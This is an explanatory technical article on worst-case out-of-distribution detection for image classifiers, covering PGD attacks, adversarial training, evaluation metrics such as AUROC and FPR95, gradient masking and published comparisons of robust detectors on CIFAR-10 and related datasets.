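# Worst-case out-of-distribution detection: adversarially robust detectors compared with likelihood and confidence baselines

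## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does the worst case add?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on, so that the system can decline to act on them. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should warn its driver and hand over control when it meets an object unlike any in its training data. In worst-case OOD detection, an opponent slightly alters the unfamiliar input in whatever way best hides it from the detector, and the detector must still catch it. Nearly all the research concerns image classifiers.

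A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, sorts small colour photographs into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If it is given a photograph of a house number, none of the classes is right, but it must still divide its probability among them. Suppose the most likely class gets only 25%. A simple rule that rejects any photograph whose highest probability is below 50% would then catch this one. But someone could alter the photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, choosing the change that most raises the highest probability. The picture would still show a house number, but the classifier might now return "truck" at 99%, and the rule would accept it.

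In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on a photograph of a chimpanzee. An ordinary classifier was overconfident. A second classifier, trained with outlier exposure, which teaches low confidence on a large set of unrelated images, correctly gave the photograph low confidence. They then searched among near-copies of the photograph, with each pixel value changed by at most 1% of the brightness range, and found one on which the second classifier was also overconfident.

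Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found the same effect as in the chimpanzee example across several datasets of unfamiliar images. They measured it with AUROC, the probability (in percent) that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 94.2. When they replaced each unfamiliar image with the most confidently classified near-copy they could find, the average fell to 1.6. Guessing would give 50, so the classifier was almost always more confident in the altered images than in genuine CIFAR-10 photographs.

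### Scores and thresholds

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that supplied the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is usually defined as one that comes from another distribution and belongs to none of the model's classes. Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. OOD detection is mainly about semantic shift. A CIFAR-10 classifier should normally still answer "cat" for a pencil sketch of a cat, which is a covariate shift, but it should give no answer for a house number, which is a semantic shift.

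A detector computes a detection score s(x) for each input x. The score is higher the more ID-like the input appears, and the detector flags x as OOD when s(x) falls below a threshold τ. Raising τ catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. To get an OOD input past the detector, an opponent tries to push s(x) above τ. Researchers have mostly compared three sources for the score.

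The cheapest is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier with K classes computes one raw output fₖ(x) per class and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With ten classes, it ranges from 10%, when the classifier favours no class, to 100%. Adding the same constant to every raw output does not change the probabilities, so confidence measures how far the top class scores above the others and does not directly measure whether any class fits well.

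A likelihood-based detector uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the ID images. The model assigns each image a probability density, and the detector flags images with low density. This approach needs no class labels, and it seems to fit the detection task more closely, since an image unlike the training data should be improbable under a good model of that data.

Another approach is to train a discriminator, a network that classifies images as ID or not ID, on examples of both. Its output for "ID" is the score. The network doesn't have to distinguish cats from dogs or model the distribution of cat images. But it needs examples of outliers, and nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a CIFAR-10 image.

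Researchers therefore use outlier data, a broad set of images that stands in for the rest of the world. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) used smoothed noise, made partly by shuffling the pixels of training images and partly at random. Most later work in this line used natural photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million of them alongside the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a typical outlier appeared only once in training. Classifiers, like discriminators, can learn from outlier data, and the standard method is outlier exposure. For either kind of detector, the OOD test images should come from other datasets, because otherwise the test measures only whether the detector recognises outliers it has already seen.

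### How small is a small change?

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the opponent may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a change. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format in which an image has 32 × 32 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value ranges from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to range from 0 to 1.

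The l∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. With an l∞ radius of 0.01, the opponent may shift all 3,072 values, but none by more than 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 radius limits the combined change. With an l2 radius of 1.0, the opponent can take one value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, shift a hundred values by 0.1 each, or shift every value by about 0.018, which is between four and five brightness steps.

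The same radius therefore allows different changes in the two norms. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it only 0.55 in l2 distance. Augustin and colleagues used an l2 radius of 1.0 for CIFAR-10, which allows every change within the l∞ radius of 0.01 that Bitterwolf and colleagues chose, and many more. Radii also differ between datasets within a single study, so a worst-case result is hard to interpret without both its norm and its radius. Bitterwolf and colleagues allowed 0.3 on handwritten digits, 0.03 on house numbers and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, while Augustin and colleagues raised their l2 radius to 7 for larger photographs.

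### Searching for the worst change

Methods for finding such changes come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so slightly that their true class is still plain, but that a model now misclassifies. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the basis of both attack and defence. PGD raises a classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, or an OOD detector's detection score. For an l∞ radius, the search works as follows.

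1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the quantity to be raised with respect to every pixel value. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each value would raise it.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, and any that has left the range from 0 to 1.
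5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then begin again from other random points and keep the best image found.

In symbols, for a quantity L, one update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where Π stands for the projection. Take a pixel value that starts at its original 0.500, with a radius of 0.01 and a step of 0.004. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.512, and the projection returns it to 0.510. In the l2 version each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change when its total size exceeds ε.

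Hein and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and a step size of 0.0075, with 40 steps in training and 200 in testing. The number of steps matters because 40 steps are just enough to move a value from the centre of the permitted range to its edge, while 200 leave time to change direction.

PGD finds a bad case but doesn't prove that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is some reassurance, though they conceded that isolated worse points might still exist. They also tested classification errors on ID images, and a search for high confidence around OOD images can behave worse. When Augustin and colleagues tried to train one type of network against perturbed outliers, the attack seemed to stop working partway through training, and the resulting network did poorly in the worst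 case. A worst-case figure from PGD is therefore an upper bound on the detector's true worst-case performance, and a weak search makes the detector look better than it is.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small on images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small after the opponent has moved:

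min over θ of the average of [ max over changes δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the training program uses PGD to search for the inner maximum. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current model, computes the loss on the altered images and adjusts θ to reduce it. Because this changes the model, the next batch needs a new search, so the method takes a lot of computation. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Augustin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack, at an l2 radius of 0.5, from zero to 70.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.2% to 90.8%.

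The scheme can also be applied to outliers. PGD perturbs an outlier to raise its score, and the model is then trained to keep that score low, as Hein and colleagues did with their noise images. Augustin and colleagues perturbed both ID images and outliers in training and called the combination RATIO.

### Robust classification, attack detection and worst-case OOD detection

The same search is used to study several problems, which are easy to confuse. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so that an ordinary classifier returns "dog". Adversarial training in its usual form aims to produce a robust classifier that still returns "cat", and it involves no detector.

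A researcher might instead want to detect adversarial examples, which are images that someone has tampered with. A detector built for this should reject the same altered cat that a robust classifier would classify. It should not flag a house number that nobody has altered.

Worst-case OOD detection concerns the altered house number. No class is correct for this image, with or without the alteration, so the detector should flag it in both cases. The detector must keep the score low across the whole neighbourhood of the original, but it does not have to detect the alteration itself. Hein and colleagues made this distinction early, calling adversarial samples "a related but different problem". One reason to keep the problems separate is that the training objective above, when used with ID images alone, constrains the model's outputs near cats and trucks but not near a house number.

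The opponent's altered image must still be OOD, because a house number changed enough to look like a truck should get a high score. Images altered within the commonly used radii mostly meet this condition, though perhaps only narrowly. Augustin and colleagues used their more robust models to push images towards a chosen class, and features of that class already appeared at an l2 radius of 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They doubted that robustness should be required beyond that radius.

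### The datasets

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images split evenly among ten classes, and 50,000 of them are for training. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. It is a hard OOD test for a CIFAR-10 classifier because some of its classes are closely related to those in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's truck class leaves out pickup trucks, according to Krizhevsky, who helped make both datasets, and CIFAR-100 has a class for them. CIFAR-100 also has wolves, which are similar to CIFAR-10's dogs.

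SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of digits, including 73,257 training images. It often serves as OOD data for CIFAR-10 models, and some experiments reverse the roles. The task tends to be easier when SVHN is the ID data. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to how little their outlier photographs look like house numbers.

ImageNet is far larger. It has over 14 million photographs, though researchers mostly use a selection of 1.2 million in 1,000 classes. Work on OOD detection usually uses subsets. Hein and colleagues removed the classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10 and used the rest as OOD test data. Augustin and colleagues trained on a subset called restricted ImageNet and used the remaining classes as outlier data.

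The usual outlier data for CIFAR and SVHN was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered automatically from the web by searching for nouns. According to Krizhevsky, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of this collection, so their images are the same size, 32 × 32 pixels. Using the full collection as outlier data therefore trains the model to reject some images it should accept, unless the CIFAR images are removed first. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them and still found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes among the rest.

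Tiny Images is no longer available. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) showed that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. Its creators responded that the images were too many and too small to clean reliably by hand. In a statement that The Next Web reproduced in *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they withdrew the dataset and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study that found hundreds of uses of three withdrawn image collections, including Tiny Images, in the months after their withdrawal. Researchers who comply with the request must train on other outliers, so when a newer detector beats a baseline from 2020, part of the difference may come from the outlier images rather than the method.

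## How is worst-case detection measured?

Whether a detector catches a given OOD image depends on its threshold as well as its score. Researchers who compare detectors usually want a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold, and most of them use AUROC. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images a detector accepts against the share of OOD images it accepts as the threshold moves. That area equals the probability of ranking a random ID–OOD pair correctly:

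AUROC = P( s(x_in) > s(x_out) )

Suppose a test uses four ID images with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD images with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.3. These make 16 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, the ID image at 0.6 and the OOD image at 0.65, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 93.75%.

The usual formula counts a tie as half a correct pair. This can matter with overconfident classifiers, because a computer may round many of their probabilities to exactly 100%, and the detector then gets credit for images it cannot tell apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked their results against a stricter version that gives no credit for ties, and none of their figures changed.

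### Worst-case AUROC

The worst-case version keeps the ID scores as they are and replaces each OOD score with the highest score anywhere within the perturbation radius:

worst-case AUROC = P( s(x_in) > max of s(z) over all z within ε of x_out )

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) use this definition in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their adversary can alter every OOD image but cannot choose which OOD images appear. They rejected a harsher version, in which the adversary also picks the image, as uninformative because a single overconfident image would bring the figure close to zero.

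In the example, suppose an attack raises the four OOD scores to 0.75, 0.65, 0.95 and 0.55. The image at 0.75 now scores below only two of the four ID images, the one at 0.65 below three, the one at 0.95 below none and the one at 0.55 below all four. That leaves 9 correct pairs out of 16, or 56.25%.

A stronger attack might lift all four scores above 0.9, which would leave no pair in the right order and make the AUROC 0. Without an attack, an AUROC far below 50 would be strange, because reversing the detector's decisions would make it a good one. Under attack, reversal does not help, because a reversed detector would accept images with low scores, and unaltered OOD images already have them. AUROCs near zero are common under attack. When Augustin and colleagues attacked their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC against house numbers fell from 96.8 to 0.0.

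### FPR95

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a detector in use has only one. The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, meaning the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. The example has only four ID images, so accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.6. At that threshold, FPR95 is 25% before the attack and 75% after it.

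FPR95 can be very high even when AUROC looks tolerable. Meinke and colleagues trained a detector called ProoD on photographs of animals and tested it on photographs of aircraft. Under attack, its AUROC was 67.9%, but its FPR95 was 100%. Both figures are possible because the FPR95 threshold depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. Every altered aircraft scored higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of animals, but the animal still scored higher in about two thirds of the animal–aircraft pairs.

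AUROC and FPR95 also react differently as attacks grow stronger. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) increased the radius of an attack on their own detector. At a radius of 16 brightness steps, the detector's FPR95 had doubled, but its AUROC had dropped by less than seven points. A good worst-case AUROC therefore does not show that a detector would reject altered OOD images at any practical threshold.

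### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers cannot compute the maximum in the worst-case formula exactly for a large network, so they bound it from above and below. Because an attack such as PGD can miss the highest score, the attacked AUROC is only an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that the score stays below some value everywhere within the radius, which a program can obtain by following the possible range of pixel values through the network. The true maximum may be lower than the certified value. Putting certified values in place of the OOD scores therefore gives a lower bound, the guaranteed AUROC. The four figures always come in the same order:

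guaranteed ≤ true worst-case ≤ attacked ≤ clean

The last step assumes that the attack keeps the original image whenever it finds nothing better. In the example, suppose a certificate shows that the four OOD scores can never exceed 0.85, 0.75, 1.0 and 0.72. Only 5 of the 16 pairs are certain to stay in the right order, so the guaranteed AUROC is 31.25 and the true worst-case AUROC is between 31.25 and 56.25.

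The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed value and the value measured under attack, so a smaller gap gives a more precise estimate. For a CIFAR-10 version of ProoD tested on CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues report a clean AUROC of 89.8, an attacked one of 46.8 and a guaranteed one of 46.1, which fixes the worst case to within a point. They also retrained an earlier certified detector by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Tested on house numbers, it had a clean AUROC of 90.8, an attacked one of 76.8 and a guaranteed one of 43.4, so in the worst case it could be fairly robust or worse than guessing.

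Tables list the guaranteed AUROC of most detectors as 0 because they have no useful certificate, meaning a proven lower bound on performance under attack. A 0 does not imply that an attack has succeeded.

### Evaluation protocols

Worst-case results depend on the test protocol, and published protocols differ widely. Augustin and colleagues used the following protocol to test RATIO and competing methods on CIFAR-10.

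- They took 1,024 images from each OOD dataset, except for a set of classroom photographs, from which they took 300.
- They altered only the OOD images, within an l2 radius of 1.0.
- For each image they ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, for 100 steps from each of five random starts, and looked for the highest class probability.
- They computed the AUROC from the highest confidences found, and averaged it over six OOD datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-100, ImageNet photographs without the CIFAR-10 classes, classrooms, smoothed noise and uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random.

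The results are described as "empirical upper bounds". One of the six datasets, uniform noise, raises the worst-case averages of both classifiers. The ordinary classifier scored 9.4 on uniform noise and 0.0 on the other five datasets, which gives an average of 1.6. The classifier trained with outlier exposure averaged 8.7, but without uniform noise its average would be 1.8.

Attacks may be least reliable on uniform noise. There, the CIFAR-10 version of ProoD had an attacked AUROC of 94.7 and a guaranteed AUROC of 35.0, whereas the two were nearly equal on photographs. Meinke and colleagues took the wide gap as a sign that a stronger attack might considerably lower the scores on noise. An average attacked AUROC that includes uniform noise is therefore probably too favourable.

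Some researchers also let the opponent alter ID images. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that may fail to stop because someone has altered a stop sign so that the car's detector rejects it as unfamiliar. Their attack lowers ID scores and raises OOD scores, so a pair counts as correct only if the lowest score found near the ID image exceeds the highest found near the OOD image. If such an attack also took 0.1 off each ID score in the four-image example, the AUROC would fall from 56.25 to 37.5.

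Meinke and colleagues did not alter ID images, partly because it is debatable how a detector should treat an altered one. Some small changes look like camera noise, and the detector should accept the result, but others make the image so untypical that the detector might reasonably flag it. Meinke and colleagues also wanted to avoid the accuracy loss that comes with making a classifier robust on ID images. Chen and colleagues responded to the first concern by altering CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness step per value to fool a classifier, and none of nine detectors flagged more than 13% of them. This result shows how existing detectors treat such images, but it is weak evidence about how they should treat them. The stop sign example is a better argument, because a sign with changes too small to notice is still a stop sign.

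A detector's worst-case AUROC also depends on the norm and radius that limit the opponent's changes. RATIO's l2 radius of 1.0 includes every change within the l∞ radius of 0.01 in Meinke and colleagues' tests, and so also every change within the 1/255 that Chen and colleagues used. If the opponent alters only OOD images, a detector's true worst-case AUROC can be no higher at RATIO's radius than at either of those l∞ radii. This ordering doesn't extend to the l∞ radius of 8/255 that Li and colleagues used, which permits l2 changes of up to 1.74, because it and RATIO's radius each allow some changes that the other excludes.

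Researchers also differ in how they combine attacks. Meinke and colleagues ran several on each image and kept the highest score. Li and colleagues ran five and averaged those results with the result on unaltered images. For a CIFAR-10 defence called ATD, the average AUROC was 87.4, but under PGD alone it was 79.6. An attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the lower figure is closer to the worst case, though it might still be too high.

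| Protocol | Images altered | Radius on CIFAR | Search | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | OOD | l2, 1.0 | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | Worst found per image |
| Chen and colleagues | ID and OOD | l∞, 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps, 1 random start | Result of the one attack |
| Meinke and colleagues | OOD | l∞, 0.01 | Several attacks, up to 500 steps | Worst found per image |
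| Li and colleagues | ID and OOD | l∞, 8/255 | Five attacks, 10 steps each | Each attack, and an average that includes clean images |

Results from different rows of this table cannot be compared directly. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 has a worst-case AUROC of 8.7 in Augustin and colleagues' tests and 25.1 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues allowed much smaller changes and searched less thoroughly, which raises the figure, but they also altered ID images, which lowers it. The two groups used different networks and mostly different OOD datasets too, so the higher figure does not show that Chen and colleagues trained a more robust model.

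Two worst-case figures are comparable only if they share the same norm, radius, OOD datasets and choice of which images to alter. The attack must also suit both detectors about equally well. Comparisons within one study usually meet the first four conditions but are more likely to fail the last.

### Weak attacks and broken defences

PGD follows the gradient of the score, so it fails where the gradient gives no useful direction, a problem called gradient masking. If the gradient is exactly zero, the image does not change, however many steps the attack takes. PGD then returns the same result whether the score is low throughout the neighbourhood or has a high peak a short distance away.

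Gradient masking is a particular problem in OOD detection because defences that train a classifier to be equally unconfident all around each outlier make the score flat there. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the gradients of their certified classifiers for handwritten digits were exactly zero around most OOD images. Starting the attack from a random point, as is usual, often made the problem worse, because at their radius of 0.3 a random change could move the image into a flat region.

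The supplement to their paper describes an attack adapted to these conditions. It first increases the image's contrast as far as the radius allows, because they had found that such images were more likely to have usable gradients. It then takes up to 200 steps, making the next step 10% longer each time one raises the confidence. When a step fails to raise the confidence, the attack goes back and halves the step length to avoid jumping into a flat region.

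The evaluation also included transfer attacks. For each classifier, new searches started from the best altered images found against all the other classifiers. An image that fools one classifier often lies near one that fools another, so this can get the search past a flat region. The effect was largest for CEDA. Without transfer attacks, CEDA appeared much more robust than it was. Outlier exposure, which has nearly the same training objective, did not show the same effect, so a single standard attack would have misleadingly ranked these similar methods very differently.

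An attack can also be weak because it raises a different score from the one the detector uses. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that scores an image by how close its internal features lie to those of the nearest class. The full detector first adjusts each image slightly, but their attack skipped this step and so searched for images that would fool a simplified version. The reported AUROC of 32.5 on CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how well the full detector would do against an attack that included the step.

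Meinke and colleagues tried to avoid both weaknesses. They always optimised the final detection score, and they combined three kinds of search:

- Auto-PGD, with 500 steps and five random restarts (except on the larger ImageNet photographs, where it ran into memory problems).
- A 200-step PGD with an adjustable step length, from seven starting points: one version of the image with reduced contrast, three random points within the radius, and three copies with a trace of noise.
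- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 trial changes and looks only at the resulting scores. It needs no gradients, so a flat gradient cannot mislead it in the same way.

They used this combination on two published defences, ACET and ATOM, both of which train on perturbed outliers. Hein and colleagues introduced ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) with noise images. ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) also selects its outliers, training on those closest to the boundary between ID and OOD. *ATOM* (2020) explains that randomly chosen outliers are mostly easy to recognise and leave the detector with a loose boundary.

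ATOM's developers released trained models of both defences, built to withstand an l∞ radius of 8/255. According to Meinke and colleagues, they claimed near-perfect AUROC under attack. Meinke and colleagues attacked the same models at a radius of 0.01, less than a third as large. The table gives the AUROC on unaltered OOD images, then under the new attack.

| Defence and ID dataset | The other CIFAR dataset | House numbers | Classrooms | Smoothed noise |
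|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 → 14.4 | 99.6 → 8.6 | 99.7 → 40.0 | 99.6 → 18.8 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3 → 0.2 | 93.6 → 0.2 | 97.5 → 9.3 | 98.5 → 15.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 → 80.5 | 95.3 → 87.6 | 98.9 → 95.0 | 99.9 → 98.3 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8 → 0.2 | 90.2 → 0.0 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 92.9 → 0.3 |

Both ATOM models and the CIFAR-100 version of ACET had almost no robustness. The original attack used a radius of 8/255, which includes every change within 0.01, so it could have found the images that broke these models but did not. The earlier figures therefore overestimated worst-case performance even under their own protocol.

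The CIFAR-10 version of ACET still performed well under the new attack, so the attack does not defeat every detector. Against ProoD, the attack was provably close to the best possible on the main test sets, where its results were within 1.4 points of the certified bound. ACET has no comparable certificate, so its figures are only upper bounds that a better attack might lower.

ATOM has since scored much higher in other comparisons. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.6 for a CIFAR-10 version under PGD at 8/255, far above what Meinke and colleagues found at the smaller radius. Li and colleagues used photographs of food as outliers, tested on different OOD datasets, and ran PGD for only 10 steps. Their model may have been more robust, or 10 steps may have been too few to find its weak points. The published figure is not enough to tell which.

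## Why do confidence-based detectors fail under small perturbations?

Confidence-based detectors score images with a classifier trained only to tell the ID classes apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the highest softmax probability, but warned that it means little on its own. Their classifier for handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on images of random noise. The AUROC was still 90 because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. The detector works only as long as ID images score higher than OOD images, and an attack can reverse that order.

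### The energy score

The softmax discards the overall level of a classifier's raw outputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

energy score = log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) )

The energy score is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a classifier's outputs. It is the negative of a quantity that physicists call free energy, so a low energy means a high score. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs 10, 7 and 7 for a cat photograph, and 4, 1 and 1 for a house number. For the house number, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 60. The confidence is 54.6/60, or 91%, and the energy score is log 60, or 4.1. The cat photograph has the same gaps between outputs and therefore the same 91% confidence, but its energy score is 10.1.

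In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, switching from confidence to the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, although the average AUROC rose by only one point.

These gains are on unaltered images. The energy score always lies between the largest raw output and that output plus log K, where K is the number of classes (log K is 2.3 for ten classes). Anyone who can raise one output enough can therefore raise the score. If a small change to the house-number image raised its first output from 4 to 11, its energy score would be 11.0 and its confidence 99.99%, both higher than the cat image's.

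### Overconfidence far from the training data

One known cause of overconfidence is the structure of the network. Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that such a classifier becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data.

1. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.
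2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good.
3. Inside that last region, the gap between the outputs of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to α.
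4. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 100%.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, for instance, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The proof holds for almost every starting point x, provided that no region has two identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output was constant. Dividing the outputs by a fixed number before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help because a larger α cancels out the division.

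Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's prediction by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. But pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so noise scaled this much is no longer a valid image, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. When they clipped the scaled values to that range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images, although the proof does not guarantee this. The theorem also does not cover every architecture, because some provably become unsure far from the data.

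### Steep slopes near an OOD image

An attack on a detector can succeed with only a small change to an image. For example, it might stay within 0.01 of a picture of a house number, and its success depends on how quickly the detector's outputs change between nearly identical images.

A classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail against a chosen change of the same size, because the chosen change makes many small effects add up. Suppose a classifier gives two classes equal outputs for an OOD image, so its confidence is 50%. Suppose each of the image's 3,072 pixel values affects the gap between the outputs, so that shifting any one value by 0.01 raises or lowers the gap by 0.002. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that widens the gap, the gap grows to 6.1 and the confidence rises to 99.8%. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, so the gap typically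 changes by about 0.1 and the confidence stays close to 50%.

Training a classifier to resist small perturbations does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues' ACET training lowered confidence around noise images. Even after PGD searched for high-confidence inputs within an l∞ radius of 0.3 of the noise, their CIFAR-10 model had an average confidence of 11%, barely above the minimum of 10%. But the model is still a ReLU network, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45 raised its confidence to 99.9%. Conversely, a classifier that is unsure far from the data can still have confidence that changes steeply around an image of a house number, so a small perturbation can raise it sharply.

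### Outlier exposure lowers confidence at points

The obvious remedy is to show the classifier some outliers and train it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this by adding a term to the usual classification loss:

average over ID images of [ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) ]

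The first term gets smaller as the probability of the correct class y rises. The second is smallest when all K classes are equally probable. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10, or about 2.30, and it is 4.15 for an outlier with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. In most of those, the researchers trained an existing classifier with this loss for ten more passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of the highest softmax probability rose from 89.3 to 97.8 on unaltered images.

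The second term depends only on the outputs at each outlier x′. In the two-class example, the outputs at the OOD image are already equal, so the term is already at its minimum for that image. But changing each pixel value by 0.01 still gives 99.8% confidence, because the loss does not penalize steep slopes. Adding randomly altered copies of the outliers to the training data would probably help little, since random changes mostly cancel out and rarely come near the worst direction.

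Hein and colleagues tested a version of this idea, called CEDA, with noise images. On new noise images of the same kind, their CIFAR-10 model averaged 10.0% confidence, the lowest possible value, and its AUROC was 100. After PGD altered the noise within a radius of 0.3, the average confidence rose to 98.5% and the AUROC fell to 3.2, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 3.5. The models for house numbers and CIFAR-100 failed in the same way.

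The CEDA model for handwritten digits appeared to resist the attack, with an average confidence of 10.2%. This exception is doubtful because CEDA later failed under transfer attacks.

Photographs make better training outliers than noise, but outlier exposure with photographs still had a single-digit worst-case AUROC in Augustin and colleagues' tests.

### Standard detectors under a one-step change

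Chen and colleagues tested several standard detectors with changes of at most 1/255, a single brightness step per pixel value. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, and averaged the results over six OOD datasets for each. The detectors included two that the baseline and outlier exposure do not cover:

- ODIN divides the raw outputs by 1,000 before the softmax and first shifts each test image slightly in the direction that raises its confidence.
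- The Mahalanobis detector scores an image by how close its internal features z lie to the nearest class. The distance to class k is (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ), where μₖ is the average feature vector of that class and Σ describes how features normally vary within a class.

The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 91.6 → 10.3 | 71.9 → 2.4 | 98.5 → 73.3 |
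| ODIN | 93.9 → 28.5 | 83.6 → 21.0 | 98.8 → 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.5 → 32.5 | 70.9 → 17.9 | 98.3 → 70.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 → 25.1 | 87.7 → 2.9 | 99.9 → 96.1 |

Every detector fell well below chance on both CIFAR datasets. Part of each drop comes from the in-distribution images, which Chen and colleagues also altered. ODIN's lead over the baseline may be partly an artefact, because the attack on it used the ordinary softmax outputs and left out ODIN's own adjustment of the image.

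The traffic-sign classifiers did better, and outlier exposure seemed to hold up well at the smaller radius. At a radius of 4/255, however, its AUROC was 66.9 and its FPR95 was 99.97%, so at the usual threshold it accepted almost every altered OOD image. The baseline's AUROC dropped to 6.4. ALOE, Chen and colleagues' adversarial training method, did better than any of these detectors at both radii on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

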